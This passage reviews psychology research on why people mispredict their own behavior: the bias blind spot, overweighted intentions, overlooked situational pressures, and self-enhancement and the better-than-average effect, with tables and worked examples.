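The studies so far are mostly by Pronin and her collaborators. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested the introspection account against two others in online experiments with 1,057 people in Canada and the United States. They found a blind spot for all 18 biases they examined, but much less support for introspection as its cause.

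In the second experiment, 404 people judged themselves and the average respondent on six biases, in separate parts of the survey, and reported how they had made each judgment. If Pronin and her colleagues were right, people should have relied mainly on introspection for themselves and mainly on general behavior for others. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Person judged | Looking inside the person's head | Considering how people in general behave |
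|---|---|---|
| Self | 4.38 | 4.67 |
| Average respondent | 4.35 | 4.80 |

People relied more on general behavior than on introspection, whether they were judging themselves or others. The preference was somewhat stronger when they judged others, so a small part of the predicted pattern remained. Mandel and colleagues then calculated how much more each person favored introspection for themselves than for others. This score correlated at .11 with the size of the person's blind spot, accounting for about 1% of the variation. It no longer predicted the blind spot once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and open-minded thinking.

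A weak correlation across people leaves open what causes the average gap. If everyone trusted introspection equally, that trust could produce the whole blind spot without explaining any of the differences between people. The strategy ratings are also doubtful evidence, because they are reports of how people reached a judgment, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people could not observe. The same objection applies to the Harvard students' reports in 2004, but not to the experiments in which observers heard recordings or students read about the limits of introspection. Mandel and colleagues did not repeat those experiments.

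They favored a simpler explanation, based on the wording of the questionnaires. Participants first read that people in general show a bias, then rate how much the average respondent shows it. Anyone who believes the description has good reason to give a high rating. The description is less informative about any particular person, so participants are freer to rate themselves as they like. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more, as this explanation predicts.

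But these results are also likely under other explanations. If people consider themselves less biased for any reason, fewer of their self-ratings will be above the midpoint. And self-ratings will vary more than ratings of an average person if people know something about how they differ from the average. A better test would be to remove the statement about people in general and see whether the blind spot shrinks.

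An earlier result that Mandel and colleagues cite is harder to explain with the introspection account. In the first study of the blind spot, in 2002, students rated themselves as less biased than the average American, but generally no less biased than one of their parents. People can't observe a parent's thoughts any more than a stranger's, so if they rate themselves as less biased only because they find no bias when they introspect, they should also rate themselves as less biased than their parents. The result fits better with Critcher and Dunning's finding that people judge individuals more kindly than groups, or with affection for one's parents.

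The blind spot is a difference between two ratings. Whatever causes it, questionnaire wording can't explain the daffodil result, because those forecasts were too high compared with what the students did.

### From explanations to forecasts

People can't introspect on what they will do next week, but they can find their present intentions, their feelings about the act, and some idea of how they would carry it out. Pronin argues that they rely on this material when they predict their own behavior. In her reading, the Cornell students predicted their own behavior from their good intentions, whereas they would have used the base rate to predict a peer's. She cites Koehler and Poon for the same asymmetry. In *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others* (2008), Pronin similarly attributes the planning fallacy partly to people's attention to their own industrious motives.

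Intentions also affect how people judge themselves when they aren't making a forecast. Kruger and Gilovich found in 2004 that people give themselves more credit for good intentions than they give others, according to Pronin, Gilovich and Ross. A person who meant to help but didn't may therefore still think of herself as helpful, and the failure will do little to lower her next forecast.

To show that people overweight their intentions, researchers need to compare how much intentions change forecasts with how much they change behavior. Suppose that students rate the strength of their intention to buy a flower, *s*, from 0 to 10, and that in a hypothetical class

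- forecast = 5% + 9% × *s*
- actual chance of buying = 15% + 4% × *s*

Each extra point of intention raises the forecast by nine percentage points but the chance of buying by only four.

| Strength of intention | Forecast | Actual chance | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 19% | −5 |
| 4 | 41% | 31% | +10 |
| 7 | 68% | 43% | +25 |
| 10 | 95% | 55% | +40 |

If the average strength is 7, the class forecasts that 68% of students will buy a flower, but 43% do. The students could forecast well from their intentions by using the second formula. Their discrimination would not change, because both formulas are straight lines in *s* and so have the same correlation with behavior. This is one way to get both the better discrimination and the larger level error that Epley and Dunning found in 2006.

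Overweighting intentions can make forecasts too low as well as too high. In this class, students with intentions weaker than 2 underestimate their chance of buying. The class average is too high because most students have fairly strong intentions, as most people probably do when asked about a good cause. The same error would make the average forecast too low for an act that few people intend but many do, such as handing in an essay late.

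The two slopes are hard to measure. A student who has just rated her intention to buy as 9 out of 10 may give a similar answer when asked how likely she is to buy, so forecasts may follow intentions closely only because students want to be consistent. A stronger design changes people's intentions, for example by having some of them read an appeal from the charity, and then compares the effect on forecasts with the effect on purchases.

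Helzer and Dunning (2012) found that students predicting their exam scores gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for. Suppose a student usually gets 70 and is aiming for 90. If she weights the two numbers equally, she will predict 80. If her aim should get only a tenth of the weight, the best prediction is 72. Much like an intention, her aim gives some information about how hard she will work, but less than she thinks.

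Past scores are a hard baseline to beat because they already reflect ambition. A student who always aims for 90 was presumably aiming for it when she got her 70s. A forecaster learns something new from her aim only if it has changed or has become easier to achieve. Likewise, a person who has meant to give blood every year and has never done so should not expect this year's intention to make much difference.

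### Feelings that have not arrived yet

Present thoughts can mislead people about the future even when they aren't predicting a good deed. In an experiment that Pronin describes, college football fans predicted how much they would think about an upcoming game in the days after it, and how happy or unhappy they would be. With the game on their minds, they overestimated both how much they would think about it and how strongly they would feel. Fans who had first written about what they would be doing on those days did not overestimate either.

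The fans' error suggests that people expect their later thoughts to resemble their current ones. When the prediction is about a good deed, their current thoughts are likely to be more favorable than their later ones. A student asked about a charity sale a few weeks away can feel her sympathy for the cause, but not yet her reluctance to stand in line when she is late for class.

Pronin's 2008 review includes a more direct example. An experimenter who said she was studying disgust asked people how much of a mixture of soy sauce, ketchup and water they would drink for the benefit of science. Those deciding what to drink right away chose about two tablespoons. Those deciding for a later session chose about half a cup, four times as much, and people deciding for someone else chose the same amount. People evidently took more account of the disgust when they were about to feel it.

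These were choices, not forecasts, but anyone who commits to half a cup and then drinks only two tablespoons has made much the same error as the students who said they would buy a flower. The result also complicates the contrast between self and other. Pronin uses it to argue that people treat their future selves rather like other people, paying less attention to what those selves will feel. Yet people forecast their own good deeds less realistically than other people's. They may give full weight to their current intentions, as they do when thinking about themselves, but neglect the feelings that will compete with those intentions, as they do when thinking about others.

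### Seeing oneself as less predictable

A person who trusts her intentions may also think her past and circumstances are less useful for predicting her future than other people's are for predicting theirs. In 2010, Pronin and Kugler reported that US students saw their own decisions and life events as less predictable than those of people close to them. They took this as a sign that people believe they have more free will than others do.

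In *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment three times, with 47 students in Hong Kong and two online samples of 126 and 858 people in the United States. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis after seeing the results. The first two replications followed the original design, in which some people judged themselves and others judged someone else. Both supported the original finding, but with weaker effects.

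In the third and largest sample, the researchers compared this design with one in which each person judged both themselves and someone else. The difference appeared again when separate groups made the judgments, but not when each person made both. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people correct the asymmetry once they see the two questions side by side. Or people may never have believed themselves less predictable than others. "Predictable" has no fixed scale, and someone who thinks only about her own life may apply a stricter standard than someone who thinks only about a friend's.

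The self-other gap in good deeds is more robust, since it appeared in the daffodil study even though each student predicted both their own behavior and that of others. Mandel's participants also judged both themselves and others, and the bias blind spot persisted whichever judgment came first. The belief that one is less predictable than others seems to fade when people make both judgments, so it is unlikely to be a main cause of the gap.

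People's belief that their own behavior is hard to predict also seems to conflict with their forecasts. Someone who really believed this should put her chance of voting near the middle of the scale, not close to certainty. The belief and the forecasts are compatible if people think they are unpredictable only to *others*, who can see their record and circumstances but not their intentions. Someone who trusted her knowledge of her own intentions would have a reason to dismiss her record along with the population base rate. This would explain why people who remember their past failures still don't use them in their forecasts, though the replications did not test this explanation.

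### A private signal and a rule for using it

This explanation requires a forecaster to have a private signal, such as an intention, and to use a rule that gives it too much weight. A student who had never thought about the daffodil sale, and formed no intention when asked, would have to predict her own behavior the same way she predicts a classmate's. For good deeds, the signal must also be favorable in most people, or individual errors would not raise the average forecast.

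The rule can be wrong even when the signal is perfectly accurate. Pronin points out that people may be sensible to trust their own introspections more than other people's, because they know their own thoughts directly and can't be sure that others report theirs truthfully. This justifies a person's confidence that she has an intention, but to judge whether she will carry it out, she needs to know how often her similar intentions have led to action. If she has acted on six of the last ten, about 60% is a reasonable starting estimate, however determined she feels today.

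A forecaster could also trust its stated intentions when predicting itself without having any private information about its own behavior. People write a great deal about what they intend to do and are sure they will do, and a language model trained on that writing might learn to talk about itself with the same confidence.

People both know their own intentions and place extra trust in them, and the forecasting studies have not fully separated these two sources of error. In the voting study, the informed strangers overestimated turnout much less than the voters did, but they had been told about each voter's interest in the election, not the voter's intention to vote. A closer equivalent of Pronin and Kugler's recordings would give strangers the voters' statements of how firmly they intended to vote. If the strangers' forecasts then rose to the voters' level, knowing the intentions would be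 enough to mislead anyone. If the forecasts stayed near the actual turnout, the error would have to come from the extra trust that people place in their own intentions.

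## Overlooking the pull of the situation on oneself

People are less likely to help a stranger when others are present, a pattern psychologists call the *bystander effect*. They may intend to help just as firmly as they would alone, so people who predict their own behavior only from their intentions will miss the effect. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested whether people miss it when they predict their own behavior, and whether they notice it when they predict what others will do.

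### Spilled jigsaw pieces

The experiment with the spilled jigsaw pieces comes from their 2013 paper. In a second version, students sat in a group of three instead of alone with the research assistant. Dunning gives the results for both versions.

| | Alone | In a group | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 |
| Peer prediction | 72% | 50% | 22 |
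| Actual helping | 50% | 23% | 27 |

The students predicted most of the drop in their peers' helping, but they overestimated how much peers would help in both situations, by 22 points for those who were alone and 27 for those in a group. They expected as much help from peers in a group as people actually gave when they were alone.

The self-predictions did not change, so their error grew from about 40 points to 67. Being in a group reduced the chance of helping from 50% to 23%, which lowered the odds from 1 to 0.3. If it reduced everyone's odds by the same factor, a student who correctly put her chance of helping at 90% when alone should have put it at about 73% in a group.

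Dunning's description suggests that the same students considered both versions. If so, they almost certainly noticed the other people in the room, and must have thought that these people would not affect them.

*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two more studies from the same paper. In one, students watched a funny or boring video that put them in a good or bad mood, and could then donate part of their participation fee to charity. Those in a bad mood gave 23% less. In the other, students marked their own quizzes and cheated more when they were anonymous. Students who predicted their peers' behavior expected both effects but underestimated them, while those who predicted their own behavior expected neither.

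### Help with saving money

The situation can also make a good intention easier to carry out. Koehler, White and John studied such a case in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010), with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who alternated between terms of paid work and study. According to the university's press release, *Students need help to save money, but don't always know it* (2010), the students set a savings goal at the start of a work term and put their chance of reaching it at about 85%. At the end of the term, 65% reported that they had reached it.

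Some of the students joined a program that required them to monitor their savings and report progress every other week. This raised their chance of success by 10 points according to the release, or roughly 11 according to Dunning. Students expected the program to make almost no difference to their own chances but to raise other people's by 17 points. Koehler writes in *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, an article for The Conversation, that students in the program and those outside it made identical forecasts for themselves.

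Forecasts for others were 6 points too high and forecasts for oneself were about 11 points too low, so the advantage of peer prediction was smaller here than in the jigsaw study. An 11-point effect is also hard to measure precisely, because even with 100 students in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 points in either direction.

A student who puts her chance at 85% also has less room to improve than an average student. If the reports raise an average student's chance from 60% to 71%, the same change in odds would raise hers only to about 90%. She should therefore expect the reports to help her less than others, but still by about 5 points.

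In a second study, the researchers asked students how much of their $8 participation payment they would give up to join the program. Most would give up no more than $1, and the most common answer was nothing. Their savings goals averaged about $5,000, so even a modestly better chance of reaching them was probably worth more than $1. But students who expected some benefit might still have refused to pay because fortnightly reports are a nuisance, so the forecasts are better evidence that students underestimated the program.

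*On the psychology of self-prediction* describes an earlier experiment by Koehler and Poon that compared the effect of a situation with that of an intention. Participants estimated their chance of taking part in an online survey for a student's research project. When the researchers called their help crucial rather than just useful, participants reported stronger intentions and made higher forecasts, but were hardly more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey began had little effect on forecasts but a substantial effect on participation. Participants gave too much weight to how much they wanted to help and too little to whether they would remember.

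### Obstacles that people already expect

Perhaps people don't think of the situation unless someone mentions it. In the same article, Poon, Koehler and Buehler tested this with shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project, and with adults they interviewed by telephone about something they hoped to do within three months. Some participants made a forecast first. Others first rated how likely obstacles or other demands on their time were to prevent them from finishing.

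| | Forecast made first | Forecast made after rating obstacles | Average forecast of those reached later | Reported finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, within 30 days | 92% | 89% | 92% | 75% |
| Telephone interviews, within three months | 64% | 69% | 67% | 31% |

Thinking about obstacles did not significantly lower the forecasts in either study. The people interviewed by telephone hadn't underestimated the obstacles. On a ten-point scale, they rated the effect of obstacles at 5.8 beforehand and 6.0 three months later, and the effect of competing demands at 6.3 beforehand and 6.5 later.

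These people expected trouble and were still too optimistic, so they must have given it too little weight in their forecasts. The researchers think people don't reduce the weight of their intentions enough when they know that something may get in the way. Part of the difficulty may be turning a rating into a change in a forecast. Someone can rate the threat from obstacles at 6 out of 10 without knowing how many percentage points to subtract for it.

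Painting a living room also differs from picking up jigsaw pieces with other people around because people already understand how circumstances affect it. They know that running out of paint will delay them, and will readily say so, but few would expect a boring video to make them less generous. When people don't know about an influence, drawing their attention to the situation might not be enough, because they would also have to learn how it affects them.

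### When people see the effect on themselves

In at least one experiment, people expected the presence of others to affect their own behavior but not that of their peers. Kogut and Beyth-Marom (2008), in *Who helps more?*, asked 107 students at the Hebrew University to imagine an e-mail from a fellow student who needed a code to download library articles. The e-mail had gone to one recipient alone, to that recipient and one other person, or to that recipient and 14 others. Some participants marked on a ten-centimeter line how likely they were to reply, and others marked how likely the average student was to reply.

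Participants rated their own likelihood of replying at 8.68 on average when nobody else had received the message and at 5.87 when 14 others had. Their ratings for the average student did not differ significantly between the two cases. The researchers did not send any real requests, but they cite earlier work in which people responded less to an e-mail asking for help when it had gone to many others. So participants probably predicted the direction of the effect correctly for themselves but missed the effect for the average student.

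Kogut and Beyth-Marom had expected this result. People tend to think they respond to the facts while others are less objective, and the number of recipients is a relevant fact. If 14 other people can supply the code, a recipient's reply is less necessary, so admitting that she might not reply is not admitting to much of a fault.

The experiment differs from the jigsaw study in several ways, including the separate groups for self and others and the much larger crowd, so it's hard to tell which difference reversed the result. But it shows that people can allow for the situation when they predict their own behavior.

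### Explaining an act and predicting it

Much of social psychology suggests the opposite of what Balcetis and Dunning found. The *fundamental attribution error* is the tendency to explain what someone does by their character and overlook obvious causes in their circumstances. In an example from In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?*, a quiet bus passenger may seem aloof, although convention discourages talking loudly to strangers on a bus. In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett added that people are less prone to this error when they explain their own behavior. According to their *actor-observer asymmetry*, people attribute their own behavior to the demands of the situation, while observers attribute it to lasting traits.

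People may overlook the situation when they predict their own behavior, even though they see it clearly when they explain that behavior, because they have not yet felt its pull. Jones and Nisbett were describing explanations, which people give during or after an act. A forecaster has only a description of the situation. Work by Balcetis and Dunning from 2008 supports this account. As Dunning summarizes it, people who predict who will give to charity focus on character and attitudes, but they emphasize the situation once they face a chance to donate.

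The 2008 finding also seems to conflict with the jigsaw study, in which people readily saw how the situation influenced others. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. When everyone faces the same collection box, a forecaster predicting *who* will give can distinguish people only by their traits and attitudes. To predict *how many* will help in each of two rooms, she has to compare the rooms. People could be good at comparing the rooms and still explain any one person's behavior by character.

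But the asymmetry in explanations may be too small to need reconciling with the forecasts. Malle's 2006 meta-analysis, summarized the next year in Malle, Knobe and Nelson's *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, combined 173 studies of the asymmetry. The average difference between actors and observers was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis, and fell to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Even at 0.095, a randomly chosen actor would give a more situational explanation than a randomly chosen observer only about 53% of the time.

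The average combines an asymmetry for negative events with the reverse for positive ones. People blamed circumstances for their own failures more than observers did, and credited circumstances less for their own successes. This is a problem for the contrast between explaining and predicting. A student who left the jigsaw pieces on the floor may mention the other people in the room because she felt their influence, or because she wants an excuse. When she forecasts that she will help, she expects to do a good deed, so she has nothing to excuse.

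The asymmetry was larger, at 0.32, in the 20 studies where people explained events in their own words instead of rating causes on a scale. Malle and his colleagues therefore looked for it again in six new studies of people's own explanations, but found no evidence of it. They did find that actors more often give *reasons*, meaning things they had in mind when they decided, while observers more often mention background causes. Kim might say she did not vote because no candidate was trustworthy, while an observer might say that she is lazy or that her family is apolitical. Both kinds of explanation can refer to the person or to the situation.

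If people also predict their own behavior by considering their reasons, they will allow for a feature of the situation only when it gives them a reason to act differently. Having fourteen other recipients is a reason to leave an e-mail unanswered, whereas a bad mood makes people give less to charity without being a reason to do so. This would explain why people expected the number of recipients, but not their mood, to affect them. The jigsaw study fits less well, because a student in a group could reason that somebody else will pick up the pieces. None of these experiments tested the idea directly.

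One other difference between actors and observers has held up. In *Perceptions of Behavioral Consistency*, a 1996 study, both members of each pair described one of them on a series of traits and rated how consistently that person behaved. People rated their own behavior as more variable than their observers did. People seem to accept in general that they act differently on different occasions, but the students in the jigsaw study still did not expect to help less in a group.

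### Embarrassment as a motive

In classic experiments on the power of situations, people ignored emergencies when others were present, agreed with a group's plainly wrong answers, or obeyed an experimenter who told them to give someone electric shocks. Psychologists often conclude that circumstances overpowered character. John Sabini, Michael Siepmann and Julia Stein objected in 2001 that the wish to avoid embarrassment and save face is as much a part of a person as generosity is. In their view, people underestimate the strength of this motive, and the experiments do not show that people underestimate situations in general.

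On this reading, a student who says she is 90% likely to help in a group has misjudged one of her own motives. She may know that two other people will be in the room but fail to anticipate how awkward it will feel to jump up while they sit still. People overestimate how courageously they will behave in embarrassing situations. The error would resemble the one in the disgust experiment, where people agreed to drink far more of an unpleasant mixture at a later session than they would drink immediately. This reading would also help explain why people mention the situation once they are in it, since by then they can feel the embarrassment.

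However, embarrassment can't easily explain all the results. It might explain why students cheat less when others can identify them, and why progress reports help people save, since people dislike reporting failure. But watching a boring video isn't embarrassing, and the survey reminder probably worked by helping people remember. Embarrassment also doesn't explain the self-other gap. Students expected the presence of others to make their peers less helpful, so if embarrassment is the cause, they had some idea how strongly it affects other people but didn't see that it affects them too.

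### Situations and base rates

A population base rate, such as the 50% of students who helped when they were alone, already includes the effect of the situation in which people acted. A forecaster who knew the rate for exactly her own situation would not need to understand the situation. Neglecting situations could therefore be just another form of base-rate neglect.

A forecaster can make one of the two errors without the other when the known rate covers several situations. Suppose people are alone on half of the occasions when somebody needs help and in a group on the other half, so they help 36.5% of the time overall. The table shows what different forecasters would predict for themselves. Those who ignore the base rate start from 90%.

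| How the person forecasts | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the base rate for each situation | 50% | 23% |
| Uses the overall base rate, ignores the situation | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Ignores the base rate, allows for the situation | 90% | 73% |
| Ignores both | 90% | 90% |

If someone forecasts her behavior from the overall rate and ignores the situation, her forecast is 13.5 points too low when she is alone and 13.5 points too high when she is in a group, so her forecasts are correct on average. Ignoring the situation makes forecasts insensitive to changes in it, but doesn't by itself make them too optimistic.

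The students' self-predictions match the last row, but they may have made only one mistake. People may learn how the presence of others affects helping by watching other people, and remember it as two rates, one for people who are alone and one for people in groups. A student who didn't use these rates to predict her own behavior would give the same forecast for both situations. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell students that 50% of people help when alone, then ask them to predict their own behavior both alone and in a group. Students who lowered their forecast for being alone toward 50% but gave the same number for the group would be using the base rate and ignoring the situation.

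The e-mail experiment is the best available evidence that the two are separate. Participants thought that the number of recipients would change their own behavior but not the average student's, so they must have judged its effect on themselves by some means other than a change in the population rate. But the experiment had only about 18 people in each group and didn't measure behavior, so it is weak support for a general conclusion.

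The progress reports in the savings study helped students save, so students in the program who overlooked this part of their situation should have made forecasts that were too low. Their forecasts were still too high, possibly because they firmly intended to save, though there could be other reasons.

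## The wish to think well of oneself

A self-enhancement motive would explain more directly than the other accounts why people's forecasts about themselves are too favorable. People like to believe they are generous, and predicting they will buy a daffodil lets them believe it without spending money. They have less reason to flatter a classmate, so they judge the classmate more realistically. Neglecting base rates or situations doesn't by itself make forecasts too favorable, and trusting one's intentions does so only when the intentions are good.

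In its most ambitious form, this explanation also accounts for the other three. Base-rate neglect, trust in introspection and neglect of the situation would all be ways of reaching a conclusion the person already wanted. The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed in 1987 that people who want a conclusion to be true search their memories for beliefs that support it, and look less hard for beliefs that don't. A student who wants to believe she is generous could recall the one sale at which she bought a flower, take her good intentions as proof, and never ask how many people usually buy one or whether she will be in a hurry that day.

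If this is right, we should expect people to flatter themselves most on qualities they value and on vague qualities, which they can define to suit themselves. They would do it more when something has hurt their self-image and less when they have nothing at stake. They also wouldn't rate themselves below average on anything they care about.

### The better-than-average effect

Most of the evidence for the motive comes from ratings of traits and abilities rather than forecasts of particular acts. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 124 articles covering 291 samples and 965,307 people. The mean difference between where people placed themselves and where they placed the average person was 0.78 times the standard deviation of those differences (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If the differences follow a bell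 curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above average.

Five very large samples supplied 95% of the participants but hardly affect the result, because Zell and colleagues used a method that gives large samples little extra weight. A simple average of all the samples was also 0.78.

The size of the effect varied a great deal with what people were rating and who they were.

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
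|---|---|---|
| Type of quality | Personality traits, 0.89 | Abilities, 0.51 |
| Difficulty of the ability | Easy, 1.10 | Hard, −0.52 |
| Desirability of the quality | Positive, 0.92 | Negative, 0.62 |
| Form of the question | Self compared with average on one scale, 0.91 | Self and average rated separately, 0.70 |
| Culture, all qualities | Western, 0.98 | East Asian, 0.40 |
| Culture, individualistic traits such as independence | Western, 1.20 | East Asian, 0.41 |
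| Culture, collectivistic traits such as loyalty | East Asian, 1.03 | Western, 0.96 |

Several of these results fit the idea that people rate themselves highly because they want to think well of themselves. Traits are vaguer than abilities and harder to check, so people have more freedom to see themselves as they like. The cultural figures also suggest that people flatter themselves on what their own culture values, though the comparison by type of trait rests on only three studies. In earlier experiments that Zell and colleagues review, the effect was also larger for traits that people considered important, and it grew after people received bad news about their intelligence.

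But the negative figure for hard abilities means that people rated themselves below average, which a wish to feel superior would not produce. People may also rate important traits more favorably simply because they are more certain about them. Zell and colleagues mention this alternative, which is based on the theory that people seek to confirm the views they already hold of themselves, flattering or not.

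Publication bias probably inflated the overall effect only a little. Under the harshest assumption tested, the overall effect fell to a still substantial 0.50, but the effect for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

Most people can also be right that they are better than average. If a few people lie constantly, they pull down the average, and most people are more honest than that. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people what percentage of others they outrank, since only half of a group can be above the median. The effect was still 0.62 in those studies. People also seem to believe their answers. In research that Zell and colleagues cite, people who thought themselves above average were willing to bet money on it, and paying people to be accurate did not stop them from overestimating their performance.

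Part of the effect may come from comparing a person with a crowd, as in Critcher and Dunning's study of the student LB. But people still favor themselves somewhat when compared with another individual. PsyPost's *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals* reports work by André Vaz, André Mata and Clayton Critcher in which people judged themselves the most moral, another individual less so, and groups the least. Differences in people's confidence in their judgments did not explain this order.

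Zell and colleagues left out studies that asked people how likely they were to do a good deed, so their 965,307 participants do not include the daffodil buyers. Their results show that people favor themselves when comparing themselves with others, but most of the data include no measure of behavior that could show whether the self-rating or the rating of others is wrong.

### Hurting people's self-image

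A more direct test is to change the motive and see whether people's judgments change with it. In one of Kunda's studies, students who hoped to go to professional school attributed a stranger's success there to qualities they shared with the stranger, while students with no such plans did not. But the students who hoped to go may simply have been better students, and a good student can reasonably treat her own qualities as typical of good students. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) therefore assigned people to the motive at random in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*.

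In their first experiment, 32 Cornell students believed they were about to take part in a role play. Half expected to act as a therapist in front of the others, and half expected only to watch. While they waited, they read facts about Beth, a successful therapist, such as that she was tall, the youngest in her family and good at the verbal part of a college entrance test. They rated how much each fact had contributed to her success, and then reported which facts were also true of themselves. The students who expected to play the therapist rated the qualities they shared with Beth 0.47 standard deviations higher than those they didn't share. The students who expected only to watch rated the shared qualities 0.14 standard deviations lower than the unshared ones.

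In the second experiment, 24 students took a test that they thought would soon become part of admission exams for graduate, law and medical schools. The researchers gave some students an easy version and told them they were in the top 15%, and gave the others a hard version and told them they were in the bottom 30%. Then, as a seemingly unrelated favor to a graduate student, the students rated how much various facts about a happily married person had helped the marriage last. Students who were told they had done badly showed a preference of 0.67 standard deviations for facts that were also true of themselves, compared with 0.11 among those who were told they had done well.

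People could have produced these results by changing how they described themselves rather than their ideas about success. In the third experiment, 20 students therefore described their own personalities a week or two beforehand. After failing the same test, they rated a stranger with their own traits 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than a stranger with traits they lacked. After succeeding, they rated the two almost equally. Students who rated strangers built from somebody else's self-description showed no such preference, so the traits were not just more attractive in general.

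The designs are clever, but the evidence is weaker than three successful experiments would suggest. The second and third only just reached statistical significance, with key test statistics of 4.37 and 4.42 against thresholds of about 4.35 and 4.41 for samples of that size. Dunning and colleagues also wrote that they had meant to test only a first wave of participants in each experiment, and stopped when the effects proved significant. Checking results along the way and stopping once they are significant raises the false-positive rate above the usual 5%.

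Even if the results hold, they don't show whether people try to think as well of themselves as possible at every opportunity or only try to repair a damaged self-image. Dunning and colleagues leaned toward the repair explanation because participants who had succeeded or were only watching showed no favoritism. But they had no group that neither failed nor succeeded, so success may have removed a bias that is normally present.

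The distinction matters for forecasts of good deeds. Nobody had told the students in the daffodil class that they had failed at anything, so if people flatter themselves only to repair damage, the motive should not have raised their forecasts. But the question itself may have been a threat, because a student who answers that she won't buy a flower for a cancer charity has to admit to being less generous than she would like.

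These experiments also measured beliefs about what makes people successful, not predictions of what participants would do. To test whether the motive affects forecasts, researchers could threaten some students' image of themselves as kind, ask all the students whether they will help somebody, and then record who does. The last step is needed because people sometimes do good deeds to restore a damaged self-image, so if the threatened students make higher forecasts, those forecasts might be right.

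### Knowing less about other people

The better-than-average effect may arise even without a wish to think well of oneself. Moore and Small, in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (2007), start from the fact that people usually know more about themselves than about others. Someone who knows she answered every question on a test correctly can infer that the test was easy and that others probably did well too, but she can't be sure they got everything right, so her best estimate of their scores is lower than her own. If she couldn't answer any of the questions, the same reasoning leads her to expect that others did better.

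A simple formula describes this reasoning:

estimate = prior + *w* × (own result − prior)

The prior is the score she expected before the test, and *w* is how far her own result shifts that estimate. *w* is larger when she estimates her own score than when she estimates someone else's. Suppose she expected everyone to get 6 out of 10, with *w* = 0.7 for herself and 0.4 for others. If she got 9, she estimates 8.1 for herself and 7.2 for others. If she got 1, she estimates 2.5 for herself and 4 for others. So she rates herself above others after an easy test and below them after a hard one.

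Moore and Small tested this with 255 people who took either an easy or a hard ten-question quiz. Before the quiz, the participants expected about the same scores for themselves as for others. The table shows their average estimates afterward.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.53 | 8.26 | 8.05 |
| Hard | 1.39 | 2.62 | 3.54 |

People who took the hard quiz overestimated their own scores by more than a point but thought they had done worse than others. After the easy quiz, they slightly underestimated their own scores and thought they had done better than others, although that difference just missed statistical significance. Overestimating oneself and thinking oneself better than others are therefore separate errors.

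The effect also appeared when people judged two strangers. In another experiment, 113 volunteers saw the completed quiz of one previous participant but not that of another. They expected the person whose answers they had seen to have done better than the other when the quiz was easy, and slightly worse when it was hard. Nobody's self-image was at stake, so a self-enhancement motive can't explain this result.

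Moore and Small did find signs of a motive in one result. They asked 251 students to guess the weights of people in photographs, and told some of them others' average score but not their own score. Because these students knew more about others than about themselves, they should have estimated a higher score for others when the task was easy. Instead, they estimated 8.38 for themselves and 7.90 for others. Moore and Small attribute this to self-enhancement, which earlier research had found to be strongest when people know how others did but not how they did themselves.

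Researchers can also give people the same evidence about themselves and another person. Bell, Burkley and Bock (2018), in *Examining the asymmetry in judgments of racism in self and others*, showed participants a list of their own racist behaviors but told them it described a fellow student. In all three experiments, participants rated themselves as less racist than this student. The student's behavior can't explain the difference, because it was the same as their own. But participants also knew their own intentions and the rest of their lives, and may have given themselves credit for both.

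Zell and colleagues describe a similar result, in which researchers gave participants their own earlier self-ratings on various traits but presented them as the average person's. Participants still rated themselves above this average. They may have been following a rule of thumb that they are better than average. That rule may come from a motive, but it could also be a learned habit of speech, and a language model that describes itself too favorably might have the same habit.

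### Below average on hard tasks

In 1999 Justin Kruger reported that people rate themselves above average on easy abilities and below average on difficult ones. His study had only 37 students, but *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) confirmed the pattern in a preregistered replication with 240 American online workers. The table shows the average percentile at which people placed themselves, where 50 is the middle of the group.

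| Ability | Kruger's students | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Abilities differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Korbmacher and colleagues gave two more groups easier or harder versions of the same abilities. People placed themselves at 66 for driving an automatic car at home, but at 41 for driving a manual car in a foreign country where people drive on the other side of the road. Saving money was an exception. People placed themselves at about 63 whether the task was to save 3% of their income or 20%, although they rated saving 20% as harder.

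People rated the difficult abilities as somewhat less desirable than the easy ones, with averages of 7.6 and 8.7 out of 10, but the motive still doesn't explain why they placed themselves at the 32nd percentile. Not minding being bad at juggling would only remove a reason to claim superiority, which should bring people back to the 50th percentile.

In one of their analyses, difficulty no longer predicted the percentiles people gave themselves once they accounted for how skilled people thought they were. This fits both Kruger's explanation and Moore and Small's, in which a hard task lowers those percentiles by making people feel unskilled.

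Kruger attributed these ratings to people's focus on themselves, which also makes them too optimistic about winning easy competitions. Moore and Small explain the same ratings as sensible guesses from limited knowledge. On either view, most people should think themselves more honest than average even if they have no wish to, because honesty counts as easy when most people tell the truth most of the time.

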